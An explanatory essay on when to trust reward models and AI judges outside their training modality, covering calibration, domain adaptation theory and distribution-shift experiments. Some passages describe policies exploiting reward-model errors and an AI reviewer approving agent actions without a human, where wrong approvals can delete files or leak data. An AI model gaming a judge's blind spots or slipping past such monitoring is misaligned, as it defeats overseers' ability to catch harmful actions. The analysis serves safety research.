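# When to trust a reward model outside the modality it was trained on

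## What a reward model does, and what it means to leave its training modality

A reward model is a machine learning model that gives an output a score meant to reflect what people prefer. The output is usually an answer from a language model (a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment). The reward model learns from comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate answers, train other models and monitor deployed systems. The wider term "judge" covers both reward models and ordinary language models prompted to compare or grade outputs.

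Most existing comparisons concern text, but developers now also want scores for answers about photographs, for generated pictures and video, for speech, and for the recorded actions of agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling tools or operating a computer. Each of these kinds of material is a modality. A judge leaves its training modality when it scores a kind of material that its training comparisons did not contain. Researchers use "source" for the distribution a model learned from and "target" for the one it is now used on.

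Researchers train models to learn a reward because nobody can write down a formula for a good email or a good summary. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting the problem in two, so that one model learns what to achieve from human feedback and another learns how to achieve it. Their plan depended on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledged that machine learning performs poorly outside its training distribution, but did not think this made the plan unworkable.

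### From comparisons to a confidence

Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model. They remove the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word, and replace it with a linear layer that turns the same state into a single number, r. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) make this swap in *The Devil Is in the Details* to turn a model that handles images and text into a reward model.

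The link between scores and human choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things by paired comparison. In it, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 4 about 98%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss for one pair as log(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is here the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. If the model puts the chosen answer ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it puts the chosen answer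 behind by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and the training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 5 to every score would not change any probability or loss, so a score of 7 means nothing except in comparison with other scores.

The loss constrains score differences only on the training pairs, so nothing in this procedure makes the gap shrink when the input is unlike the training data. For any other input, the network still produces an internal state and the linear layer turns that state into a score. The logistic function then turns the difference between two scores into a percentage, so an 88% for a pair of screenshots looks the same as an 88% for a pair of essays.

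In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic compared their reward models' predicted percentages with the choices people made on held-out data. The two matched very closely for models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, while the percentages were slightly too low for models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. They concluded that the scores could be trusted, "at least on-distribution". Their worst counterexample was a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent account with mistakes in it, such as a total of 270 electors (270 is the number needed to win; the total is 538). The reward models scored the fluent reply much higher, even though the language and topic were ordinary. Bai and colleagues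 suspect this happened because people had written both replies, while the training comparisons contained only model-written text. That may not be the whole explanation, since a hurried human rater might have made the same choice.

### Judges that answer in words

*RightDiff* (2026) sorts current judges into language models that are only prompted to compare two answers, the score-giving reward models described above (also called scalar or discriminative), and generative reward models, which are trained to write out a judgment and end with a verdict such as "A" or "B". A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts words, and its input contains the request, both answers and some instructions. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the losses for both the score-giving and generative types. The generative loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns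 to the correct letter.

That probability also gives the judge's confidence. *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines a generative judge's reward as the log-probability of the verdict token, given everything before it. When the judge reasons first, that includes its reasoning. If the written argument concludes that A is better, the letter A becomes nearly certain, however weak the argument was. Sampling several judgments and counting the verdicts gives another measure of confidence, but takes several times as much compute.

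Evidence is mixed on whether generative judges, which write out an assessment, handle new material better than judges that only give a score. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that generative judges generalize more robustly to unfamiliar datasets. But on three text benchmarks, *Think Twice* (2025) found that judges that write a critique before scoring did not consistently beat score-giving ones, although larger judges trained specifically to reason did. Wang and colleagues trained both types on the same image and video comparisons. On a benchmark of answers about images, the generative version scored 66.6% against 64.3% at 8 billion parameters, but 60.5% against 61.2% at 4 billion. On generated images, the score-giving version did better at both sizes. Written reasoning is useful for inspecting why a judge reached its verdict, but these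 results give no reason to trust the judge more in a new modality.

### Three routes into other material

One of Wang and colleagues' example tasks pairs a photograph with the question "What is the attire of the kayaker?" and the response "Yellow". Suppose a judge trained on text has to choose between "yellow" and "red".

The simplest arrangement gives the judge only the question and the two answers, without the photograph. The judge can still rank the answers by plausibility, phrasing or length and return a confidence, so its verdicts look normal. This arrangement can't rank two images generated from the same description, because the judge receives identical text for both and the gap between their scores is zero.

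Another arrangement converts the material to text first. A captioning model describes the photograph, a speech recognizer transcribes a recording, or software extracts a web page's structure as a list of headings, buttons and fields. In one stage of training, Wang and colleagues replaced the images and videos in 20,000 comparisons with captions written by GPT-5. The judge then works only with text, the modality it was trained on, but its judgment depends on what the converter includes.

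The third possibility is to attach an encoder, a separate network that turns an image or a sound into a list of vectors. A small network called the projector then maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model processes picture and text as one sequence, and the scoring layer or verdict comes at the end as before. Because the parts are separable, a developer can train the model to judge using text alone and add pictures later. Wang and colleagues begin by training on 400,000 text comparisons, and they freeze the encoder and projector during that stage because text-only data can't train them. They name two obstacles to transferring what the model learned from text. The new tasks have a different structure (the "task gap"), and the inputs are of a different kind (the "modality gap").

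### Unfamiliar inputs, lost information and a changed standard

When a judge does badly on the other side of one of these routes, the cause matters, because the repairs have little in common.

The inputs may simply be unfamiliar to the reward model. For example, word-for-word transcripts of two spoken answers might have no punctuation and many "um"s and false starts. People reading them would still prefer the more accurate answer, but a reward model trained on edited prose may mark that answer down because its speaker hesitated more. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the right verdict for any given input stays the same. Training on more examples that resemble the target inputs can fix it.

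The judge's input may lack the information needed to choose the correct answer. If the caption of the kayak photograph reads "a man paddling down a river", nobody can tell from it whether the jacket is yellow or red. If the jacket is yellow in 60% of all the photographs that would get this caption, the best possible judge working from the caption is right 60% of the time. A larger or better-trained judge can't exceed that limit unless its input changes. Using an encoder doesn't remove the problem, because small print in a screenshot can be lost at the encoder's resolution.

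Or people may want something different in the new setting. When comparing written recipes, they might favour the one with exact quantities, numbered steps and a table of substitutions. When a voice assistant reads the recipe aloud in a kitchen, the same people might prefer the short one. A reward model trained on the written comparisons can process every word correctly, apply the rule it learned, and still choose the wrong recipe. Because the standard has changed, correcting the model takes new human comparisons.

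A rough way to tell these problems apart is to give a careful person exactly what the judge receives. If the person can't decide either, information was lost before it reached the judge. If the person has the full material, follows the guidelines behind the original text comparisons, and still disagrees with the people who use the system, the standard has changed. If the person has no trouble but the judge fails, the likely cause is unfamiliar input. Real cases often involve all three.

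Research on transfer tends to assume that the standard for a good output stays the same across domains. Li and colleagues moved judges between three datasets of image-and-text tasks and assumed that some common representation predicts the right label in all of them. That is reasonable when every dataset rewards faithful and helpful answers about pictures. The assumption needs evidence when one domain is essays and the other is mouse clicks, and the error bounds of domain adaptation theory include a term for the error that results if it fails.

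### Accuracy and calibration

The accuracy of a model that judges pairs of answers is the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Calibration is a separate property. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it by example: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The paper measures miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

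Ten verdicts are enough to see how it works.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points | 6 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 5 points | 1 point |

The judge is right on 6 of 10 items, so its accuracy is 60%. Its expected calibration error is 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 points, all of it overconfidence. Another judge might get the same six right and report 60% confidence every time. That judge would have zero calibration error, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which verdicts to double-check. Ten items are far too few for a reliable measurement, because in a group of four, a single verdict changes the accuracy by 25 points.

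Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce overconfidence, and Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective. It divides the model's raw outputs by one constant fitted on held-out examples. For a Bradley-Terry judge, a constant of 2 would reduce a score gap of 2 to 1, and the winning answer's predicted probability from 88% to 73%, without changing which answer wins. But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the test data, so a constant fitted on essays isn't guaranteed to work on screenshots. Earlier work cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under distribution shift.

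### What an error costs

How accurate a reward model needs to be depends on how its scores are used. The least risky use is picking the best of several outputs. A language model writes, say, 16 answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the reward model errs, one user gets a worse answer to one request, and the language model might have given that answer anyway. Benchmark accuracy is a decent guide here. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in this role and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they selected.

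A reward model's errors do more harm when its scores are used for training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) shifts towards whatever scores highly, so if the reward model overrates some feature of an answer, the policy can learn to include that feature in every later answer. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized policies against only one of the two. The two reward models' scores agreed early in policy training but later diverged, with the one not used for optimization giving lower scores.

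Accuracy on a fixed test set is a weaker guide to a reward model's quality when the model is used to train a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares generative judges of creative writing that reason before answering with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed story pairs at every size, but the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. In one setting, the policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the measured run, while the direct judge's policy peaked at 961. The ranking of two judges can therefore reverse once a policy is optimizing against them. The ratings came from a larger learned judge rather than from people, and the two versions also differed in training method, so the result does not show that reasoning itself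 made the policies worse. When a judge is used outside its training modality, its inputs have already shifted from its training data, and they shift further as the policy changes.

Oversight of a deployed system leaves the least room for error, because a wrong verdict can let a harmful action happen. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a mode in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's restricted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this mode with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7, and only 3 of those denials ended with a question to the user. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. Wrong denials also cause harm, since users who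 tire of interruptions switch to a mode with no restrictions. But a wrong approval can delete files or leak data before any person has looked. Raw agreement is a poor measure of such mistakes, because a judge that approved all 720 actions would have matched 99% of the reviewing agent's decisions. An overseer needs to know how many of the 713 approved actions a person would have stopped, which requires people to check approvals as well as denials.

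## What domain adaptation theory can promise about a new modality

Domain adaptation theory is about models trained on one distribution (the source) and used on another (the target). In the standard setting, a developer has many labeled source examples and many unlabeled target examples, like someone with a text judge and a folder of unrated screenshots. The theory covers any model that chooses between two labels, including a judge that chooses between "A is better" and "B is better", though researchers developed most of it with spam filters, product reviews and handwritten digits in mind. The judge's error is 100% minus its accuracy, so a coin toss has an error of 50%.

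The results below concern verdicts and not the confidence attached to them, so temperature scaling cannot improve any of the guarantees.

### A bound on the target error

The central result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a class of models, such as all the judges that one network could become under different weights, and prove that every judge in the class satisfies

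target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The quantity d is the HΔH-divergence, where H stands for the class. Half of it, ½d, is the largest difference between how often two judges in the class disagree on source pairs and how often they disagree on target pairs. This difference lies between 0 and 100 percentage points and doesn't depend on human verdicts. The joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single judge in the class can reach, with both errors measured against human verdicts.

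The proof is short. Write h for the judge in question, h* for the judge that reaches λ, and ε(h, h*) for the rate at which they disagree. Whenever h is wrong about a pair, either h* is wrong about it too or the two judges disagree. This is the triangle inequality for errors, and it gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

where the subscript T marks the target. By the definition of d, the two judges disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source, so

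ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½d

h and h* can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h, h*) is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Substituting this and writing λ for ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) gives the bound.

Suppose a company trained a judge on comparisons of customer support emails and wants to use it on support chats. The judge errs on 10% of the emails. The rate at which any two judges in the class disagree differs by at most 6 points between emails and chats, and the judge in the class with the lowest combined error errs on 4% of emails and 5% of chats. The bound on the trained judge's chat error is then 10 + 6 + 9 = 25%, so it must be right about at least three chats in four. It is probably right more often. If chats had the same distribution as emails, its error on chats would be 10%, but the bound would still be 10 + 0 + 8 = 18%, because the best joint judge's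 4% error is counted once for emails and once for chats. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) criticises bounds of this type for staying loose even when the source and target distributions are the same.

Disagreement between raters makes the bound worse for preference data than for spam. If individual raters disagree with the majority on 20% of pairs, no judge can get below 20% error against individual choices in either the original modality or the new one. That makes λ at least 40% and the bound at least 60%, even with no shift between modalities. Scoring the judge against the majority verdict of several raters removes much of this problem.

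To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier mislabels 40% of each, the estimate of ½d is 100 − 40 − 40 = 20 points, and if it mislabels none, the estimate is 100 points. They tested this on Amazon reviews, using a linear model that predicted whether a review was positive from the most frequent words and word pairs. Clothing reviews were the target. The easier it was to tell another product category from clothing, the worse a model trained on that category did on clothing. The distance was therefore useful for ranking sources, but its numerical value wasn't usable, since for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half.

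Working from samples also requires a correction, which grows with the flexibility of the model class. For the linear models in that experiment and about 5,500 unlabelled reviews per category, the published formula gives a correction of roughly 900 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 420 million reviews. Judges built on language models are far more flexible than a linear model over 1,600 word counts, so their correction would be larger with the same number of samples.

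### Why the bound is empty across modalities

One judge might always prefer the more detailed answer, while another prefers the more detailed answer to a text request and the less detailed answer to a request that includes a photograph. A network large enough to handle both kinds of request can represent either judge. The two judges agree on every pair of essays and disagree on every pair of answers about a photograph, so ½d is 100 points. With the source error and λ from the support example, the bound is 119%, and it would stay above 100% even if the source error were zero.

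The bound is also uninformative whenever the hypothesis class can separate source from target perfectly. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) illustrates this with a drawing of circles and squares. Screenshots and essays are very easy to tell apart, so any judge that receives the screenshot itself belongs to a class for which the bound is uninformative.

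A less flexible class doesn't solve this, because it can lower the measured divergence while raising λ. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect on divergence with two intermingled samples that a linear classifier fails to separate and a nonlinear one separates fairly well. At the extreme, a class that contains only "always choose A" and "always choose B" gives zero divergence between any two distributions. But if the order of the answers is random, both of those judges are wrong on half the pairs in each modality, so λ is 100%.

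A bound above 100% is not evidence that the judge will fail. It covers the worst pair of models in the class, and Rosenfeld and Garg object that nobody chooses the true labels to defeat a particular model. If someone did, test accuracy would be 0%. Their method measures only how far one rival model can disagree with the judge being evaluated, but it requires an assumption about the true labels. Models do sometimes transfer without a guarantee. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on plain handwritten digits correctly read more than 55% of digits laid over colour photographs, where guessing would get about 10%. Models trained on labelled examples of those overlaid digits got more than 95%. A developer who expects a text judge to do as well on images may be right, but this bound can't justify that expectation.

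### What unlabelled data cannot reveal about λ

λ includes the target error of the best joint judge, and measuring an error requires correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a source model in the first place. In their review experiment they left λ out, on the grounds that one good rule probably exists for all products: count the positive words and the negative ones. That is a judgment about reviews, and a reasonable one. The equivalent judgment about a new modality is often the very thing in dispute.

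People want the recipes from the previous section detailed on the page and short when a voice assistant reads them out. Suppose the judge sees the same text in both cases, and people's preference reverses on 40% of pairs. The inputs have identical distributions, so the divergence is zero. But any fixed verdict on a reversed pair is wrong in one of the two settings, so λ is at least 40%. A developer who compared the inputs without collecting new verdicts from people would find no difference.

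If we add a tag to each input that marks whether the recipe is for reading or listening, a flexible class contains a judge that follows the right standard in each setting, and λ can fall to zero. But the tag also lets the class separate source from target perfectly, which pushes the divergence to its maximum. A small λ therefore shows that some judge in the class could satisfy both groups of people. In this example, training on written recipes alone would not produce that judge, because those comparisons contain no example of the spoken standard.

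*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves an alternative bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source's labelling rule and the target's. This term doesn't depend on the class of models, and it could be estimated in practice. One group of people could judge a sample of target pairs under the guidelines used for the text comparisons, while another group judged the same pairs as users of the new system. Their rate of disagreement, beyond what two groups of raters normally show, would estimate the change of standard. This would still require collecting human judgments in the new modality.

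Collecting such verdicts takes far less work than the theory's alternative. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, human verdicts on 400 randomly drawn target pairs are enough to estimate the judge's error to within about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the divergence and λ. With more labels, training on the source data as well can even do harm. For values close to those of the review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that their bound favours training on the target alone once about 3,130 labelled target examples are available.

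### The impossibility theorems

The bound applies to a judge that learned from source data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even an algorithm that also learns from unlabelled target inputs cannot, in general, do without either the divergence term or the λ term. The paper examines three assumptions: small divergence, small λ, and covariate shift (the same input has the same right verdict in both domains). Small divergence and small λ together are sufficient for learning to succeed, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. In that case, for any algorithm and any amount of data, some labelling of the target satisfies the assumptions but gives the algorithm an error of 50% or more at least half the time.

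One construction for covariate shift with a small divergence uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points. Each model in the class cuts the line at a single threshold. Because the odd and even points alternate, no such model can separate the two sets well, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as the spacing does. The even points could all have the label 1 or all have the label 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because source and target share no points and so no point can have two different labels. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases and must give the same answer. Its error rates on the target in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

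In the example with covariate shift and a small λ, the target lies in a narrow stretch of the line where source data are rare. A model can adopt either labelling of that stretch with little increase in its source error, so λ stays small in both worlds. Again, the data do not show which world is real.

The jump between modalities resembles these toy examples in one important respect, which is that no pair of essays is also a pair of screenshots. The covariate shift condition, that the same input gets the same verdict, therefore holds automatically and rules nothing out. A developer who defends a text judge by assuming covariate shift probably means something stronger, for instance that people prefer the accurate answer in both settings and that the judge has learned to recognise accuracy. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

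Like the bound, the theorems concern the worst case. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and conclude that its success depends on the two tasks being related in some way that the developer has to know about or assume.

### Importance weighting and overlap

Where covariate shift does have consequences, there is a classical method for using it. Importance weighting counts each source example in proportion to how much more common it is in the target. The weight for input x is

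w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

where p_T and p_S are its probabilities in target and source. Averaging the weighted source errors estimates the target error, with no target labels.

Suppose 90% of the source comparisons involve short answers and 10% long ones, and the judge errs on 10% of the short and 30% of the long, so its source error is 12%. In the target, short and long answers are equally common. Short comparisons therefore get a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, and long ones a weight of 5. The weighted error is 5% + 15% = 20%, which matches the judge's error in the target if length is the only thing that changed.

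The method needs overlap, meaning every kind of input in the target has a reasonable chance of appearing in the source. If long answers made up only 0.1% of the source, their weight would be 500. A sample of 1,000 comparisons might then contain a single long one, and the estimated target error would change by 50 percentage points depending on whether the judge got that pair right. If the source contained no long answers, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. A text-only dataset has no screenshots, so no reweighting of its comparisons can represent them. Overlap can also fail within one modality. Johansson and colleagues observe that plain greyscale digits give no coverage of digits on colour photographs.

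Weighting can also increase error when overlap holds but the standard has changed. In an example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, with numbers added here, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labeled 1, except those between 0.85 and 0.95, which are labeled 0. All target inputs lie above 0.95. The model has to answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Without weighting, it sets the threshold at 0.85 and answers 0 throughout the target. With weighting, only the source examples above 0.95 count, so it answers 1 there. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the true label is 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if the standard has changed and the label is 0. The developer can't tell which case applies, because the available data look the same in both.

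### Whether a shared representation closes the gap

In modern judges, the encoder and projector place images and words in one space. If a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" end up close together there, comparing answers about the photograph may be similar to the comparisons the judge was trained on.

Domain-adversarial training applies this idea directly by training a network to produce features with the same distribution in source and target. A second network is trained to predict from those features which domain an input came from, and the first is trained to make those predictions fail. When this succeeds, the divergence between the two sets of features is close to zero. If the source error is also low, two of the three terms in the bound are small.

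Zhao and colleagues show with a simple example that the third term, λ, can then be as large as possible. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have the label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have the label 1 below 1.5. A model that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both, so λ is zero. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the two sets. Both then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no classifier can tell them apart, but every point has opposite labels in source and target. Any model's source error and target error therefore add up to 100%, so reducing one increases the other.

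They also prove a lower bound for cases where the labels occur in different proportions. Suppose a judge marks single items as acceptable or not, and people accept 90% of chat answers but only 50% of an agent's attempts at computer tasks. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, the judge must accept the same share of each. A judge that accepts 90% of everything is wrong about at least 40% of the agent's attempts, and one that accepts 50% of everything is wrong about at least 40% of the chat answers. Anything in between splits the 40 points. The general theorem is

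source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

where each D is a Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. The theorem applies when D_labels is at least as large as D_features, and it holds even if source and target pass through separate encoders, as text and images usually do. It is weaker than the simple count: for 90% and 50% with perfect alignment it guarantees only about 7 points of combined error. For a judge of pairs it often guarantees nothing. Shuffling the order of the answers makes "A is better" correct half the time in every modality, so D_labels is zero. That is no reassurance, because the labels in the example with the shifted intervals were evenly balanced too.

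Experiments on digit images support this. In four transfers between digit datasets, Zhao and colleagues found that target accuracy under domain-adversarial training rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. Ordinary overfitting might produce a similar curve. In a more controlled test, Johansson and colleagues removed more and more digits from the target while leaving the source alone. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as the source and target label proportions diverged, even when both domains used the same kind of images. Yet when they kept the learned features and refitted only the final classifier on target labels, the model did almost as well as one trained fully on the target. The features still held the necessary information, but the classifier learned from source labels had failed.

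Another of their examples shows how training can pick the wrong rule from good features. In a version adapted to comparing answers, the more accurate answer is always the longer one in the source and always the shorter one in the target. A judge that relies on accuracy scores 100% on both. A judge that relies on length, a shortcut that predicts the right verdict in the training data without being the reason for it, scores 100% on the source and 0% on the target. Each feature taken alone has the same distribution in both settings, so a developer cannot tell from the source labels or the alignment of the features which judge they have.

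### Captions, transcripts and lost information

Captioning or transcribing the new material turns it into text, which restores some overlap with the training data but also turns many different inputs into the same text. Johansson and colleagues prove that passing inputs through a fixed representation can never lower λ and may raise it. They also show that covariate shift can hold for the original inputs and fail for their representations.

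The kayak photograph from the previous section, whose caption doesn't say whether the jacket is yellow or red, shows how. Suppose the jacket is yellow in 60% of the source photographs with this caption but only 20% of the target photographs, perhaps because they come from a club with red kit. The right answer for any particular photograph is the same in both settings, but the most likely answer given only the caption changes from yellow to red. A judge that reads only the caption and has learned to answer "yellow" is wrong 40% of the time on the source and 80% on the target. Importance weighting would not help, because the caption is equally common in both settings and its weight does not change. In their own bound, Johansson and colleagues put the extra 40 points of error in a separate term that they label unobservable.

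Transcripts have the same weakness because they omit tone of voice. "Great, thanks a lot" may be sincere on most calls to a booking line and sarcastic on most calls to a complaints line, and only the tone distinguishes the two. The term for lost information is zero if the original can be fully reconstructed from the representation, but such a representation also keeps whatever separates the modalities, so it doesn't increase their overlap.

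*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) makes the best theoretical case for text as a bridge. It shows that, with unlimited source data, a representation guarantees that a model trained on one domain does as well as possible on the others if and only if it meets two conditions. Some single predictor using the representation must do as well as possible on all the domains, and the same range of feature values must occur in each domain, though their frequencies may differ. Descriptions in words come close to meeting these conditions for many tasks, since a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog get similar descriptions. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet.

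Their argument covers only tasks for which the description preserves the information that decides the label. "A dog on a beach" is enough to classify the animal, but it doesn't help choose between two generated pictures of a dog on a beach when one of the dogs has five legs, which is the kind of choice a judge of generated images has to make. They also prove that some knowledge of the target is necessary. For every target outside the source's range on which a learned representation beats a constant one, which ignores its input, there are many on which the learned one does worse.

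### The assumptions behind a claim of transfer

None of these results shows that a text judge will fail on images, speech or agent actions. They show what a person who expects it to succeed has to assume, and unlabelled data cannot settle most of it:

- The judge has a low error on fresh source comparisons. This is the only item that existing text data can establish.
- Whatever decides the right verdict survives in the judge's input, after any captioning, transcription or encoding. If some of it is lost, the loss does no more damage in the target than it did in the source.
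- People apply the same standard in both settings, or the judge has had labelled examples of the new one.
- The target inputs fall within the range that the source covered, in the features the judge actually uses. Otherwise there must be a specific reason to think that its rule extends further.
- Of all the rules that fit the source comparisons, training found one that also works on the target and did not settle on a shortcut.
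- The target inputs used for testing are a fair sample of those the judge will meet. Every bound here assumes a fixed target distribution, whereas a policy trained against the judge keeps changing what the judge sees.

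## Shifts within text: how accuracy and confidence come apart

Text can fall outside a judge's training distribution. Translation is a mild example, because the judge still reads text and still has to pick the better summary. People presumably want much the same from a French summary as from an English one, so most of the assumptions behind a claim of transfer are plausible. To test the judge, researchers can translate items that people have already compared and reuse the original verdicts instead of collecting new ones.

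### Translated summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than those behind current judges. The reward model's training data included human comparisons of English summaries. For test comparisons of the same kind, they machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They then checked how often the model gave the higher score to the summary that people had preferred in English. Results were similar across the three languages, and those below are averages.

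| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That is about 87% for the English originals and 86% for translated summaries of English texts. Translating the summaries would then have lowered accuracy by almost 7 points but confidence by only 1, so a developer monitoring average confidence would have noticed almost no change. Translating only the source texts lowered accuracy by 2 points and confidence by about 6, which is why calibration improved.

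Machine translation may account for some of the lost accuracy. If people preferred a summary for its wording and the translation lost that wording, no judge could tell why they preferred it. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) also found that scores for translated responses were unreliable, and suggests distortion as the cause. But translation problems don't justify the model's confidence, because a well-calibrated judge would have become less confident whether the translation or its own limitations caused the errors.

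### Overconfidence close to the training data

Switching languages is hard to do by degrees, so LeVine and colleagues also altered English words at random. Each word had a fixed chance of being deleted, being replaced by a random English word, or having a random word inserted beside it. At a 25% chance, one of their example sentences ends "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not".

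Light alterations to the summaries reduced accuracy faster than confidence, making the model more overconfident. With heavier alterations, confidence also fell sharply, until the model was better calibrated than on the original summaries. This improvement means little, since a well-calibrated model can still be too inaccurate to be useful. Translated summaries gave results similar to those at about a 15% chance of alteration, where the model was overconfident.

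LeVine and colleagues suspect that the model treated French as nearly English because its pretraining text contained many languages. A French sentence and its English equivalent would then produce similar internal states, and the scoring layer would process both as ordinary input. If they are right, judges in a new modality face a similar risk. An image that has passed through a projector or a captioning model can produce internal states similar to those from training, even when the rule the scoring layer learned no longer picks the better answer. Confidence may then stay high while accuracy falls.

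The experiment is only suggestive, because it covers one small model and one task. LeVine and colleagues say that random word changes don't represent any real shift, and that the human preferences may no longer apply to heavily altered text. Altering the source texts had surprisingly little effect, even when they were completely random, so the model apparently got much of its accuracy from the summaries alone.

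Developers also can't count on confidence to fall when the input is very strange. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, then gave them images from a dataset with no digits. Most of the methods they tested still returned confident predictions. Scrambling may have worked differently for the summary judge because it damages both summaries in a pair, which would shrink the gap between their scores.

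### What image classifiers show about calibration

Ovadia and colleagues also distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images kept calibration error low under slight distortion, but the error rose substantially under stronger distortion.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under strong distortion. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, although five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under moderate or strong distortion, so the advantage didn't come from extra capacity alone. Most reward models have no comparable mechanism. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that the standard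 type gives a single score and doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. It describes alternatives that also give upper and lower bounds for each score.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compares 180 image models from 16 families and finds that calibration worsened more slowly under distortion in some newer families, including Vision Transformers, which apply to images an architecture designed for language. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on strongly distorted ones. Using 300 times as much pretraining data made little difference to calibration.

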